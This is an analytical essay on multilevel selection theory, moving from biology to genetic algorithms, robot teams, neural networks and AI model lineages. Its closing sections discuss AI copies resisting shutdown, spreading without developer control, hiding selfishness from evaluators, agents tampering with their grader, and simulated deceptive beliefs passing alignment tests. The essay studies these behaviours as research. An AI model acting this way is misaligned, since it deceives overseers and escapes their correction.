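Bourrat concedes that species may be an exception. A species has no standard size, so one species could split often while another rarely splits but gains many more members. He adds that species with few members might go extinct more often and split less often, which would bring the two counts back into agreement. He leaves it to biologists to find out whether this happens.

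The size of a species has limits, since the Earth can feed only so many animals, but the limits are too wide to matter much. If the smallest species that can survive has a thousand members and the largest possible one has a trillion, the members of a group of species could multiply about 1.5 times as fast as the species themselves for 50 species lifetimes. That is 250 million years if a species lasts five million.

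This is a large concession, because Damuth and Heisler recommended MLS2 mainly for species. Bourrat's argument is therefore weakest where they thought MLS2 was most useful, and strongest for cells and organisms, to which Okasha and Michod later applied MLS2.

Collectives can also have parts that are not members. A termite colony has a mound as well as termites, and two colonies with identical termites might found different numbers of new colonies because one inherited a better mound. Bourrat says that the two kinds of fitness are then no longer necessarily linked. He doesn't find this surprising, because the biologist has chosen to compare two things that only partly overlap.

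Bourrat seems to concede too much here. The number of termites still equals the number of colonies times their average size, whatever else the colonies contain. If that size has limits, the two long-run rates must agree, with or without the mound. Types A and B, by contrast, consist only of members, yet their rates differ as long as size can change. The rates therefore agree because size is limited, and the dependence of wholes on their parts contributes much less than he suggests.

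### What Bourrat keeps

Bourrat doesn't want biologists to stop using the two terms. Early in a transition, biologists can easily follow either cells or groups. Later, it may be too hard to work out how each cell's traits affect the number of new groups. Counting groups is then the only practical option, and this is what MLS2 describes.

Neither approach is better in general. Bourrat shows that an MLS1 equation with accurate long-run fitnesses becomes the MLS2 equation when a biologist lumps together everything that happens inside each collective. The MLS2 equation is simpler, but it gives only the total change inside a collective, whereas the MLS1 equation can separate the change caused by competition among members from the change caused by offspring that differ from their parents.

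Bourrat (2021), in *Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection*, defends realism about levels, but he bases it on functional units instead of two kinds of fitness. A functional unit is a collective whose members interact with one another differently than with outsiders, so that together they form a bounded system. An organism is a functional unit. One could apply Price's equation to half an organism, or to a herd of zebras that a biologist has grouped only to count them, but neither is a functional unit.

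In *Supplementary Material for Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection*, Bourrat suggests testing whether a collective makes a difference by imagining that we take each member out and measure its trait alone. The collective has added nothing if the average is the same as it was inside, but if the average differs, the interactions among the members are responsible. He also requires that collectives with the same mixture of members have the same trait, because otherwise the effect might be an accident of how the observer drew the boundaries.

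Bourrat proposes a new pair of terms to distinguish functional units that reproduce as wholes from those that do not. In MLS1\*, collectives multiply only as a by-product of their members' multiplication. In MLS2\*, they have an additional means of multiplying, such as assigning certain cells to found new groups. During a transition, a population goes from arbitrary groups to MLS1\* and then to MLS2\*.

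Slime moulds show why such a mechanism matters. When these single-celled organisms gather to reproduce, some cells form a stalk and die, while others become spores. The same cell could do either, so a biologist who predicted its long-run success from how fast it had been dividing would be wrong.

The new distinction is meant to be factual. A biologist can discover whether a collective has its own means of reproducing, and this question is close to whether herds have parents and offspring. Bourrat and Okasha therefore both think that something real changes when groups begin to reproduce as wholes, but Bourrat denies that this change is in the relationship between two kinds of fitness.

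### Weaker forms of independence

If members and collectives are so closely linked, it is hard to see how selection could favour altruism at one level and oppose it at the other. Bourrat's 2024 paper distinguishes two senses in which biologists might call levels independent. Strong independence would mean that what happens at one level does not affect the other, which he thinks is impossible when collectives have a limited size. Weak independence means only that we can change the strength of selection at one level without changing it at the other, even though collectives depend on their members.

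Bourrat tests whether several methods satisfy weak independence, using a population of two collectives with two members each. The members of the first have trait values of 1 and 2, and those of the second have 2 and 3. He then lowers the 2 in the second collective to 1 without changing that member's number of offspring. This changes the strength of selection among members, which he measures as the slope of relative fitness on the trait. A method passes if it still gives the same strength of selection among collectives.

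| Method | Selection among members | Selection among collectives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price's equation | From 0.5 to 0.25 in the second collective | From 0.5 to 1 | Fails |
| Contextual analysis | From 0.25 to 0.15 | From 0.25 to 0.85 | Fails |
| Bourrat's method | From 0.6 to 0.3 | Stays at 1 | Passes |

The first two methods fail because a change in one member's trait also changes the average of its collective. Bourrat's method avoids this by dividing each member's trait into the value it would have alone and the part that comes from living in the collective. Selection among members then acts on the first part and selection among collectives on the second, so

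Δz̄ = Cov(ω, α) + Cov(ω, γ)

where ω is now the relative fitness of a single member, α is the value its trait would have alone, and γ is what the collective adds. Changing α for one member need not change γ for any of them.

Woodlice, which lose water more slowly when they huddle together, may be a real example. If a woodlouse became better at retaining water on its own, the benefit of huddling might stay the same, because the two effects could depend on different mechanisms. Bourrat notes that only an experiment could show whether this is true.

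The method is useful when members can live alone, but the test seems too strict for contextual analysis. In Bourrat's example, each member's number of offspring originally equalled its own trait value plus its collective's average, w = z + Z. He then changed one trait but not the number of offspring, so the population no longer followed this rule.

We could instead change the environment so that each member's own trait has twice the effect on its number of offspring, which gives w = 2z + Z. Contextual analysis then gives a coefficient of 2 for the member's trait and still 1 for the collective's. The coefficients for numbers of offspring are independent in this sense, though dividing by the new average to get relative fitness would change both slopes. Whether two levels of selection count as weakly independent therefore depends partly on what we change to test this.

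## Parts of algorithms and of neural networks

A genetic algorithm is a program that searches for good solutions to a problem by breeding them. Each individual is a list of numbers that describes one possible solution, such as the dimensions of a ship's hull. The program scores the individuals, combines the numbers of high scorers to make new individuals, changes a few numbers at random, and repeats. The programmer decides what selection acts on, whereas a biologist has to watch goats to learn whether selection acts on herds.

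This can meet Lewontin's conditions even though a person wrote the rules. The forum post *the selfish machine* points out that the conditions don't specify why some units reproduce more than others, only that the reason isn't chance. It compares this guided selection to the domestication of animals. Some programmers have also written algorithms that select groups of solutions, and they call different versions MLS1 and MLS2.

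### Collectives of solutions

Sobey and Grudniewski (2018), in *Re-inspiring the genetic algorithm with multi-level selection theory*, describe the Multi-Level Selection Genetic Algorithm (MLSGA). They designed it mainly for problems with two conflicting objectives, such as making a hull both light and cheap. Such problems have a set of best solutions, called the Pareto front, rather than a single one. A solution on the front can be improved on one objective only by making it worse on the other.

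MLSGA starts with 600 random solutions and groups similar ones into six collectives. Members breed only within their own collective. The program then erases the two collectives with the worst scores and refills them with copies of the best members of the other four. If an erased collective had 40 members, each of the four remaining collectives supplies 10 copies.

Yuen, Ezard and Sobey (2021), in *Epigenetic opportunities for Evolutionary Computation*, credit MLSGA with bringing multilevel selection into the field. This gives MLSGA too much credit, since Wu and Banzhaf had already used group selection to evolve partial solutions that work together. Sobey and Grudniewski object that such earlier programs did not clearly have separate units of selection at each level.

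In MLS1, the same score determines which members breed and which collectives survive. In MLS2, members and collectives have different objectives, and MLS2R swaps those objectives. A fourth version, MLS-U, contains collectives of all three types. The last two columns of the table show the average distance from the true Pareto front to the nearest solution found on two standard test problems, averaged over 30 runs, so lower is better.

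| Version | Objective for members | Objective for collectives | Problem ZDT1 | Problem ZDT6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLS1 | Average of both | Average of both | 0.160 | 0.294 |
| MLS2 | First | Second | 0.846 | 0.0032 |
| MLS2R | Second | First | 0.0040 | 0.0034 |
| MLS-U | Varies | Varies | 0.016 | 0.055 |

MLS1 moved quickly towards one part of the front but found few solutions elsewhere on it, so it was the best version when the task was only to minimise the average of the two objectives. On ZDT1, it solved this simpler task in 49 generations. MLS2R took 169, and MLS2 had not solved it after 500.

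The results of MLS2 and MLS2R on ZDT1 differ by a factor of more than 200, although both give members and collectives different objectives. Sobey and Grudniewski explain that selection on members is more efficient than selection on collectives, so members should get the harder objective. The harder objective is the second in ZDT1 and the first in ZDT6. A good result for "MLS2" therefore depends heavily on which objective is assigned to which level.

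MLSGA slightly outperformed two leading algorithms, NSGA-II and MOEA/D, on most of the five test problems. On ZDT1, for example, its distance was 0.00395, compared with 0.00416 and 0.00414. But this comparison used whichever of MLS2 and MLS2R did better on each problem. Someone with a new problem would have to try both versions or know which objective was harder. On more complex problems, Grudniewski and Sobey found that the simple form of MLSGA could not compete with the best algorithms unless the problems had constraints.

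They therefore put stronger algorithms inside the collectives. Grudniewski and Sobey (2018) tried three in *Behaviour of Multi-Level Selection Genetic Algorithm (MLSGA) using different individual-level selection mechanisms*. Each did better inside MLSGA than alone, except MOEA/D on problems without constraints.

### Two breeding methods in one program

In *cMLSGA*, Grudniewski and Sobey (2021) later combined two algorithms in one program. It has eight collectives; four breed by one method and four by another. At intervals, the program erases the worst collective and refills it from the other seven.

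Grudniewski and Sobey tested 22 pairs of methods on 100 problems. The pair that gained most from being combined did better than either method alone on 67 problems and worse than both on five. Pairs of similar methods gained little, and they concluded that how much the two methods differ matters more than how strong each one is.

They then ranked cMLSGA against eight other algorithms. Its average rank was 3.2 on problems with two objectives and 3.4 on those with three, compared with 3.9 and 3.7 for the runners-up. It was also more consistent. On problems with two objectives it never came lower than sixth, while the runner-up came seventh or lower 11 times out of 60. Specialised algorithms often beat it on the problems that suited them.

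These rankings probably overstate cMLSGA's performance a little, because Grudniewski and Sobey chose the pairs of methods using the same problems. The rankings also don't separate the benefit of selecting collectives from the benefit of using two methods. Running the program again with the same eight collectives, but erasing one at random each time, could separate the two benefits.

### What the labels mean

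Programmers use "fitness" to mean the score that determines which solutions breed, whereas Damuth and Heisler used it to mean success in surviving and reproducing. Giving collectives a different score changes why they succeed, but it doesn't give them offspring. Groups A and B ranked differently under MLS1 and MLS2 because they divided their offspring differently, without being scored on different traits.

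Sobey and Grudniewski also associate MLS2 with emergent characters, such as a group's ability to communicate. But every version of their program scores a collective by averaging over its members. Under MLS2, the score is the average of the members' results on the second objective, and this average is an aggregate character.

By the 1988 definitions, every version of MLSGA includes some of both kinds of multilevel selection. When the program eliminates a collective for its poor score, any good solutions in it are lost too, even if identical solutions survive in better collectives. A solution's collective therefore affects how many copies the solution leaves, which is MLS1. Eliminating collectives by score is also MLS2, because Damuth and Heisler counted differences in extinction between collectives as MLS2.

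Reproduction by collectives is harder to find. In MLSGA, the four surviving collectives contribute equally to each new one, much like the ponds that exchanged newts. If we divide the credit, each survivor gets a quarter of each of the two new collectives, or half a collective in total. If we also count the survivor itself, its collective fitness 2 is 1.5, whether it ranks first or fourth, and each erased collective has zero.

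In cMLSGA, a refilled collective inherits its solutions from the surviving collectives but keeps the breeding method of the collective that the program erased. Each method therefore always has four collectives, even if they come last every time. Selection among collectives can improve the solutions, but it can't make a breeding method more common.

A programmer could bring cMLSGA closer to MLS2 by replacing the worst collective with a copy of a single better one, including its breeding method. Collectives would then have clear parents and could differ in how many daughters they produced. But this might make the algorithm perform worse, since one breeding method could take over and eliminate the variety that makes the algorithm reliable.

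### Teams of robots

An older experiment compared selection on individuals with selection on groups more directly. In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) simulated teams of ten small wheeled robots that had to push tokens to one side of an arena. A small neural network controlled each robot, and the robot's genome, a string of bits, set the strengths of the network's connections.

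The teams of robots faced three tasks. In the first, the tokens were small enough for one robot to move, and the robot that delivered a token got a point. In the second, the tokens were large and took at least two robots to move, and every member of the team got a point for each one delivered. The third task had both kinds. A robot could ignore the large tokens, collect small ones for itself, and still get points for the large ones its teammates delivered, so helping to move large tokens was altruistic.

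Waibel and colleagues bred 100 teams for 300 generations in four ways. Teams were either uniform, with ten copies of one genome, or mixed, with ten different genomes. The program chose parents by either their own scores or their team's total.

| Task | What worked best | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Small tokens | Mixed teams with individual selection | Mixed teams with team selection did worst |
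| Large tokens | Uniform teams | Their best scores were up to 70% higher than those of mixed teams |
| Both | Uniform teams | Mixed teams with individual selection collected most of the small tokens but very few large ones |

For uniform teams, it made no significant difference in any task whether the program selected individuals or teams. All ten robots in a team had the same genome, so a genome's chance of selection was the same either way.

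Mixed teams did better in the first task because they tried 1,000 genomes per generation, while uniform teams tried only 100. When the researchers removed this difference, mixed teams with individual selection did no better than uniform teams. In the other two tasks, uniform teams still did better after the researchers equalised the number of genomes and gave points only to the robots that moved a token. Waibel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to learn to cooperate with copies of oneself than with nine different partners who change every generation.

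Price's equation helps explain these results. In uniform teams, all the variation lies between teams, so no robot's genome can gain at the expense of its teammates' genomes. In mixed teams of ten formed at random, only about a tenth of the variation lies between teams, so selecting teams has a weak effect, though it still changed how robots behaved in the third task. Under team selection, the program chose parents at random within successful teams, so a robot gained no advantage over its teammates by collecting small tokens for itself. These mixed teams collected a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones, although their total scores were no better than under individual selection.

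"Team selection" also covers two kinds of descent. Each robot in a new mixed team had parents from two old teams, so the team could have as many as 20 parent teams. In Damuth and Heisler's terms, this is MLS1. A new uniform team had at most two parent teams, and usually one, because the program combined the parents' genomes only 5% of the time. Parentage among uniform teams is therefore clear enough for MLS2. Since every team had ten robots, the two kinds of collective fitness would rank uniform teams in the same order.

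Later researchers no longer chose between the two levels. *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity* (2017) treats individual and team scores as separate objectives, so that a program can select for both. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (2017) reviews experiments in which success depends both on how well robots do their task and on how the environment affects their chances to mate.

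Some recent work applies the theory of altruism to systems without selection. *Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems* (2026) uses Hamilton's rule to decide when one team should give a robot to another. The robots change teams but don't have offspring, so this is neither MLS1 nor MLS2.

### Weights have no offspring

Breeding is now an unusual way to train a neural network. Most networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The loss measures how wrong the output is. For each weight, the training program calculates how the loss would change if the weight rose slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

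new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

In a simple example, a network's output is the product of two weights, *a* and *b*. The correct output is 3, the loss is the squared error, and the step size is 0.05.

| | Before | Slope of the loss | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight *a* | 1 | −4 | 1.2 |
| Weight *b* | 2 | −2 | 2.1 |
| Output | 2 | | 2.52 |
| Loss | 1 | | 0.23 |

The slope for *a* depends on *b*, so *a* would change by a different amount if *b* were different. What happens to a weight therefore depends on the network it belongs to. This resembles MLS1, in which what happens to a member depends on its group.

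But MLS1 concerns how many offspring a member leaves, and there is still one *a* and one *b*. If we count each new weight as the offspring of the old one, every weight has exactly one offspring, so the selection term in Price's equation is zero. The transmission term accounts for the entire rise in the average weight, from 1.5 to 1.65. Gradient descent can give each part of a network credit for its effect on the whole without making any part more common than another.

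Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, nevertheless argues that the two processes are closely related. Under certain assumptions, evolution approaches gradient descent, because the expected change in a trait follows the slope of fitness. Price's equation shows why. Imagine many complete networks whose values of *a* differ slightly. Over such a small range, relative fitness rises or falls with *a* in nearly a straight line, so

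Cov(w, a) ≈ slope of fitness × Var(a)

The variance acts as the step size. If there are several weights, they must also vary independently and have equal variance for the average network to move in the steepest uphill direction.

The mathematical connection is real, but the units under selection are complete networks, and the weights inside a network don't compete with one another. The one network that an engineer trains corresponds to the average of the imaginary population, and an average has no offspring. The result therefore supports an analogy between training and selection at a single level, but gives no reason to treat weights as members in MLS1.

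Steven Byrnes suggests a different comparison in a forum discussion called *natural selection vs gradient descent*. He argues that evolution mostly produces an algorithm that lets an animal learn during its life. On this view, training a network is more like one animal's learning, and evolution is more like the search for a good network design and training method. This comparison fits the definitions better, because a connection in a brain can grow stronger without leaving more connections like itself.

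*Design for an Individual* takes the analogy in the opposite direction, using ideas from neural networks to explain evolutionary transitions in individuality. Networks can learn to act as a whole without a central controller, and the paper proposes that natural selection could organise the relationships among evolving units in a similar way. Organisms correspond to the components of a network, and the relationships between organisms correspond to its connections, so this mapping doesn't treat weights as members either.

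### Coalitions inside a network

The most direct attempt to apply selection to the parts of a network is *Fruit of Preterition*, a 2026 blog post that sets out what its author calls coalitional Darwinism. It describes how units that once competed could become a new individual. The units have to keep out cheats from elsewhere, police cheats that arise among them, and suppress competition among themselves. Selection can then act on the whole coalition. In the terms used for the origin of organisms, this is a transition towards MLS2.

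Policing need not be perfect, because selection can't detect very small differences. In a population of *N* units, chance outweighs an advantage smaller than about 1/*N*. Suppose a member gains an advantage *s* by cheating and costs its collective *r* times as much. According to the post, this kind of cheating can spread and persist if

1 / (number of members) ≤ s ≤ 1 / (r × number of collectives)

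With a million members, a thousand collectives and an *r* of 10, *s* can range from 0.0001% to 0.01%. A smaller advantage would be lost in chance variation among members, and a larger one would do so much harm that selection among collectives would remove it. The post suggests that the remaining conflicts provide variation that selection can act on later.

The author wants the theory to apply to circuits in Claude, Anthropic's language model. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that carries out a task. The author leaves for later posts the link with feature learning, in which a network learns to represent useful patterns in its data.

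That link will need something to replace the population sizes in the formula, because a network normally has only one copy of a particular circuit, while a population can contain a million copies of a gene. Training involves chance, since each step uses a random sample of the data, and this may hide a circuit's small effects on the loss. But this randomness would limit how precisely training adjusts a circuit, whereas the formula describes whether a cheat becomes more common. For now, coalitional Darwinism is a theory about replicators that may suggest hypotheses about networks.

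### Experts that leave copies

Engineers could make the comparison more literal by copying parts of networks. Some language models contain many experts, which are smaller networks that each process only some of the text. Engineers can create experts by copying a trained layer several times and training the copies separately. The copies are then the layer's offspring, but if every copied layer has the same number of offspring, no layer is fitter than another.

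Now suppose that engineers have 100 models, each with eight experts. Thirty models have version P of one expert and 70 have version Q. The models with P score 90 points on average and those with Q score 60. The engineers build 100 new models by copying each expert from an old model, which they pick separately for each expert with a probability proportional to its score. On average, P's share rises from 30% to 39%, because the models with P have 2,700 of the 6,900 total points.

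This is MLS1. Experts leave different numbers of copies, and two identical copies of P can differ in success because they belong to different models. Each new model may draw on eight old ones, so it has no clear parents.

P may have succeeded only because it started out in models whose seven other experts were good. Repeated mixing would reduce this advantage, since P would end up with many different partners, like the animals in Wilson's trait-groups. Engineers could also test P directly by swapping it for Q in the same model and comparing the scores.

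The table applies Damuth and Heisler's definitions to this case and three others.

| What engineers do | Do parts differ in survival or number of copies? | Do models have offspring? | Kind of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the weights of one model | No | No | Neither MLS1 nor MLS2 |
| Delete the least useful parts of one model | Yes | No | Selection among parts, but only one collective |
| Build models from experts in many old models | Yes | Not clearly | MLS1 |
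| Copy the models with the highest scores | Yes, but all the parts of a model succeed together | Yes | MLS2 if we count models, MLS1 if we count parts |

In the last case, a useless expert can spread as long as it stays in a successful model, just as a useless gene can spread in an asexual organism that does well for other reasons.

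## AI models and their descendants

A trained AI model is a file of weights. A company can run millions of copies of it at once, each serving different users, and engineers can also use the file to make new models. A model can therefore succeed by having many running copies or by having many successors, much as a herd can have many goats or many daughter herds.

Damuth and Heisler wrote about organisms, so applying their terms to AI requires interpretation. The most natural interpretation treats each running copy as a member and the model as the collective. MLS1 would then mean counting running copies and asking how the model they belong to affects how fast they multiply. MLS2 would mean counting models and asking which leave successors and which disappear.

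### Where new models come from

Engineers have four main ways of making a new model from an old one.

| Method | What engineers do | What the new model inherits | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train an existing model further on new examples | Its weights, with some changes | Usually one |
| Distillation | Train a new model to imitate an older one's outputs | Behaviour, but not necessarily weights | One or more |
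| Merging | Combine the weights of several models, for example by averaging them | A mixture of weights | Two or more |
| Retraining | Train a new model from scratch with an older one's data or methods | Data, design or training recipe | Often unclear |

A chain or tree of models linked in these ways is a model lineage. Descent is clearest for fine-tuning. Developers who share a fine-tuned model in a public repository often name the model they started from, so others can trace its ancestry. A merged model may have two parents or 20, like the town whose first inhabitants came from 20 villages.

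A model's parents are hardest to identify when engineers train it from scratch. They may use one company's design, another's training method, and text from a third company's model. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich call this borrowing horizontal transmission, because the traits come from contemporaries instead of parents. They argue that natural selection explains less as lineages exchange more traits.

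Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, considers borrowing fairly harmless to an evolutionary account because it can speed up the search for better models without changing which models count as better. This view is reasonable if we want to know which traits will spread, but not if we want to count offspring. When every company adopts a new training method, the method becomes more common although no model has gained a successor. In Price's equation, such a change belongs to the transmission term.

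Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, doubts that today's language models reproduce. He describes them as systems with "persistence without descent", which companies retrain and update so that improvements accumulate. This description fits a model that its owner replaces with a new version every few months, since there is one system before the update and one after it. It fits less well when developers fine-tune a public model in 50 different ways and the original remains available, because that model then has 50 offspring, while another may have none.

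### Counting models

Dalla Riva treats whole trained models and their lineages as the units of selection. He compares training a single model to an organism's development. Selection starts afterwards, when people decide which models to keep, fine-tune, distil or abandon.

Dalla Riva's theory concerns which differences in the world a language model keeps track of. For example, a model that treats French and Italian as the same language will be worse at predicting the next word in either. He proves that this extra error is zero only if the model distinguishes all the situations that call for different predictions in its training text. The proof describes the best possible predictor and does not guarantee that training will produce one.

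He then sets out conditions under which selection among models would reduce the error:

- New models inherit much of their parents' structure, with some variation.
- Models with less error are more likely to become parents.
- A model's success does not depend on which other models exist.
- The tasks that people use models for stay roughly the same.

Under these conditions, selection on average favours models with less error, though they may never reach the best possible design if no series of changes leads to it. Dalla Riva also ran an experiment with a population of very small language models, using translations of books such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Selection towards lower error was weak but persistent.

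He says that the conditions are more plausible in such experiments than in commercial markets. The third condition is especially doubtful in markets, because a model that would have attracted many customers may attract few if a competitor releases a better one first. Markets also contain few large models. Chance outweighs an advantage smaller than about 1/*N*, so if ten models competed, luck would largely outweigh advantages of less than about 10%.

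Dalla Riva distinguishes training, which rewards a model for predicting the next word, from developers' choice of a parent model, which depends on benchmarks, customers' preferences and performance in use. A proof's validity may have little effect on the next word but a large effect on a benchmark score. Selection among models can therefore favour abilities that training on text encourages only weakly.

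This resembles MLS2 because Dalla Riva counts units that have parents and offspring of their own. But he doesn't count the running copies, so his account has only one level of selection unless we add the copies as members. He also measures fitness by a model's performance across many tasks, whereas collective fitness 2 is the number of successors. The two measures agree only to the extent that developers build on the models that perform best.

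### Counting running copies

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count instances instead of models. An instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so one copy of a larger model counts as several instances. A lineage is all the instances that share an inherited policy, such as those of one model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year.

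Instances earn revenue and attention, which allow more instances to run. In Lo and Zhao's model, a self-directed instance puts everything it earns into this growth, while an aligned instance uses a fraction *c* of it to help humans. Each cycle has a probability *p* of a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, after which instances need restoring. Humans restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*.

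If humans offer no other rewards and *s* is above one half, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run has this share of aligned actions:

aligned share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(A/H)/r

Here *r* is 2*s* − 1, which measures how strongly humans favour aligned instances. *A* is how well a lineage can restore itself and *H* is how much humans can add. If the result is negative, the share is zero, and if it is above 1, the share is 1.

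The first term is the value of alignment as insurance. The second reflects the help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, and the third reflects the lineage's ability to manage without humans.

Suppose a shock occurs in 10% of cycles, helping humans costs 20% of an instance's earnings, humans never restore the wrong instances, and AI can't restore itself. The best share of aligned instances is 0.1 / 0.2, or 50%. A half-aligned lineage loses 10% of its growth in a normal cycle, but a fully self-directed one dies out in the first shock. If *s* falls from 1 to 0.9, the best share drops to 39%.

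If humans restored aligned and self-directed lineages equally, alignment would never spread. Aligned instances might make humanity richer and better able to support AI, but self-directed lineages would share that benefit without giving anything up for it. Altruism fails to spread within a single mixed group for the same reason.

Lo and Zhao count members, as MLS1 requires. But MLS1 also requires that belonging to a collective affects a member's fitness. In their basic model, two instances that make the same choice have the same expected number of offspring whatever lineage they belong to, so b₂ in a contextual analysis would be zero. If one lineage could restore itself better than another, its instances would gain from belonging to it, and the model would include MLS1. No lineage produces daughter lineages, so the basic model has no MLS2 either.

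They also assume that instances of a lineage choose independently. This assumption matters a great deal, and they say it is most natural for separately deployed copies and only an approximation when several instances make up one larger copy. The table uses the same invented numbers as before and is calculated for the case where humans target perfectly.

| AI's ability to restore itself, as a share of humans' | Best aligned share if instances choose independently | Best aligned share if a whole lineage acts together |
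|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 41% | 100% |
| 20% | 32% | 0% |

A lineage whose members always make the same choice can't protect itself by mixing the two choices, so the better choice takes over completely. Running copies of an AI with identical weights may often make the same choice in the same circumstances, so it is doubtful that they choose independently. The model can therefore predict some alignment or none, depending on what counts as an individual.

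### Two families of models

Suppose families X and Y each had one model a year ago. Their companies have since replaced both models. X now has 2 successors with 30 million running copies in total, and Y has 6 with 3 million.

Y is fitter by collective fitness 2 because it has six offspring models and X has two. X is larger, with 30 million copies, but we can't tell whether it is fitter by collective fitness 1 without knowing how many copies each family had at the start.

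| Copies a year ago | Copies now per copy then, X | Copies now per copy then, Y | Fitter by collective fitness 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million in each family | 3 | 0.3 | X |
| 20 million in X, 1 million in Y | 1.5 | 3 | Y |

Y may therefore be fitter by both measures. But if the families started with equal numbers of copies, the two measures rank them differently, for the same reason they rank groups A and B differently. X's successors average 15 million copies each, while Y's average half a million.

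The answer can change again if we count computing power. If a copy of a Y model needs 20 times as much computing power as a copy of an X model, Y's 3 million copies amount to 60 million of Lo and Zhao's instances, while X's copies amount to 30 million.

| Question | Facts that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Which family's models leave more successors? | The parents of each new model, and how many models each family started with |
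| Which family's copies multiply faster? | The number of running copies at the start and at the end |
| Which family uses more computing power? | The number of copies and how much power each one needs |
| Why do copies of one model multiply faster? | What happens when both models have the same price, publicity and customers |

The last question is harder to answer than its counterpart in biology. Contextual analysis needs groups whose members differ. All copies of a model have the same weights, so for any trait fixed by the weights, each copy's value equals the group average, and the regression can't separate b₁ from b₂. It could do so only for traits that vary among copies of a model, such as the instructions or tools that customers give them.

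The within-group term in Price's equation is also zero for identical copies, as it is for the uniform teams of robots. Selection can act only where models differ, or where customers have set up copies differently.

Bourrat's argument that the two kinds of fitness must agree in the long run doesn't apply here. A herd needs at least one goat, but a model can exist as a stored file with no running copies, and engineers can still fine-tune it. The number of models could therefore keep growing while the number of running copies stayed the same. In practice, money may link the two counts, since a company can't train successors forever if nobody uses its models, but this might not hold for a model that a government or a charity supports.

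### Selfish AI and the comparison with breeding

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection is likely to make advanced AI selfish. Boudry and Friederich set out his argument in *The selfish machine*. AI systems differ, later ones retain features of earlier ones, and some spread more than others, so they meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Natural selection usually produces organisms that put their own survival and reproduction first. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, for example among relatives or between partners who can return favours. Hendrycks thinks these circumstances are unlikely to hold between humans and much more capable AI, so he expects the systems that spread to be those that seek power and resources for themselves.

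Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by refusing to breed from aggressive ones. Boudry and Friederich think the key factor is who controls reproduction, and so far people have decided which AI systems to develop and release. They add that a domesticated animal isn't necessarily safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs, and an army might select AI for its ability to kill.

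MLS2 can have any cause, so it can occur when humans choose the parents. Selection still works in that case. Muir chose which cages of hens to breed from, and the hens changed. But human choice does affect which traits we should expect to spread. Boudry and Friederich have the better argument on this point, because Lewontin's conditions alone don't imply that selfish traits will spread.

But people control the reproduction of models more closely than that of running copies. A few companies decide which of the largest models have descendants. Running copies multiply because millions of users decide to start them, and some programs start more copies without human approval. The comparison with breeding is therefore more convincing for models than for running copies.

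Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI would be dangerous if it "went feral", meaning that it copied itself and competed for resources without human supervision. The first sign might be a rise in the number of copies running on computers the developer doesn't control. A biologist who counted only models would miss it, because copying the same weights to a thousand new computers creates no new model.

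The level also affects what "selfish" means. Suppose the copies of one model resist being shut down. Each copy lasts longer, which helps the model if success is measured by the number of copies. But the developer may refuse to build on the model, and then it leaves no successors.

Now suppose that copies of another model readily shut down to free computing power for other copies. Each copy behaves altruistically, yet the model may spread, as with the teams of identical robots. The model might still take resources from humans, so cooperation among copies is not evidence that a model is harmless.

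Breeders can only select against traits they notice, so a capable AI system might work out how people choose between systems and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system with a motive to do this must already be selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness began. For natural selection to explain it, AI would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against the trait. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

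This is a good reply to the claim that selection would create selfishness from nothing, but it is less reassuring about behaviour that begins in training and then spreads because it raises a system's score. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. If developers use such scores to choose which systems to breed from, they may choose the ones that are best at cheating.

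### When test scores decide which models have successors

Eicher (2026) simulates this problem in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, treating each model as a set of beliefs. Each belief has a signal, which affects the model's score on an alignment test, and a value, which is the belief's real effect on the world. A deceptive belief has a positive signal and a negative value. Models with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and in the simplest version each new model is an exact copy of one parent.

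Let ρ be the correlation between signal and value. If both follow normal distributions centred on zero, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This gives 25% when the test reveals nothing about value (ρ = 0), about 10% when ρ is 0.8, and zero when ρ is 1.

With ρ at zero, selection raised the average share of deceptive beliefs to about 35%. Selection removes beliefs with negative signals, but when test signals are unrelated to value, half of the remaining beliefs are harmful. With ρ at 1, no beliefs were deceptive. Stronger selection made the population settle faster but had little effect on its final makeup, so making the test stricter did not make up for its inaccuracy.

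In another version, beliefs came from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive cluster. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of beliefs, about 32% of beliefs in the final population were deceptive. This comparison overstates the rise, since some beliefs in the neutral cluster are also deceptive, combining a positive signal with a negative value. In the most complex version, Eicher found that deception fell significantly without a loss of test performance only when evaluators improved, tests adapted and beliefs mutated.

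Under the 1988 definitions, the beliefs in Eicher's simulation can be treated as members and the models as collectives. A model passes on all its beliefs together, so a harmful belief can spread alongside beliefs that score well, much as a useless expert can spread in a successful model. The process is MLS2 if we count models and MLS1 if we count beliefs. But real models don't contain a list of separate beliefs, so the simulation is better evidence about selection by imperfect tests than about what happens inside a model.

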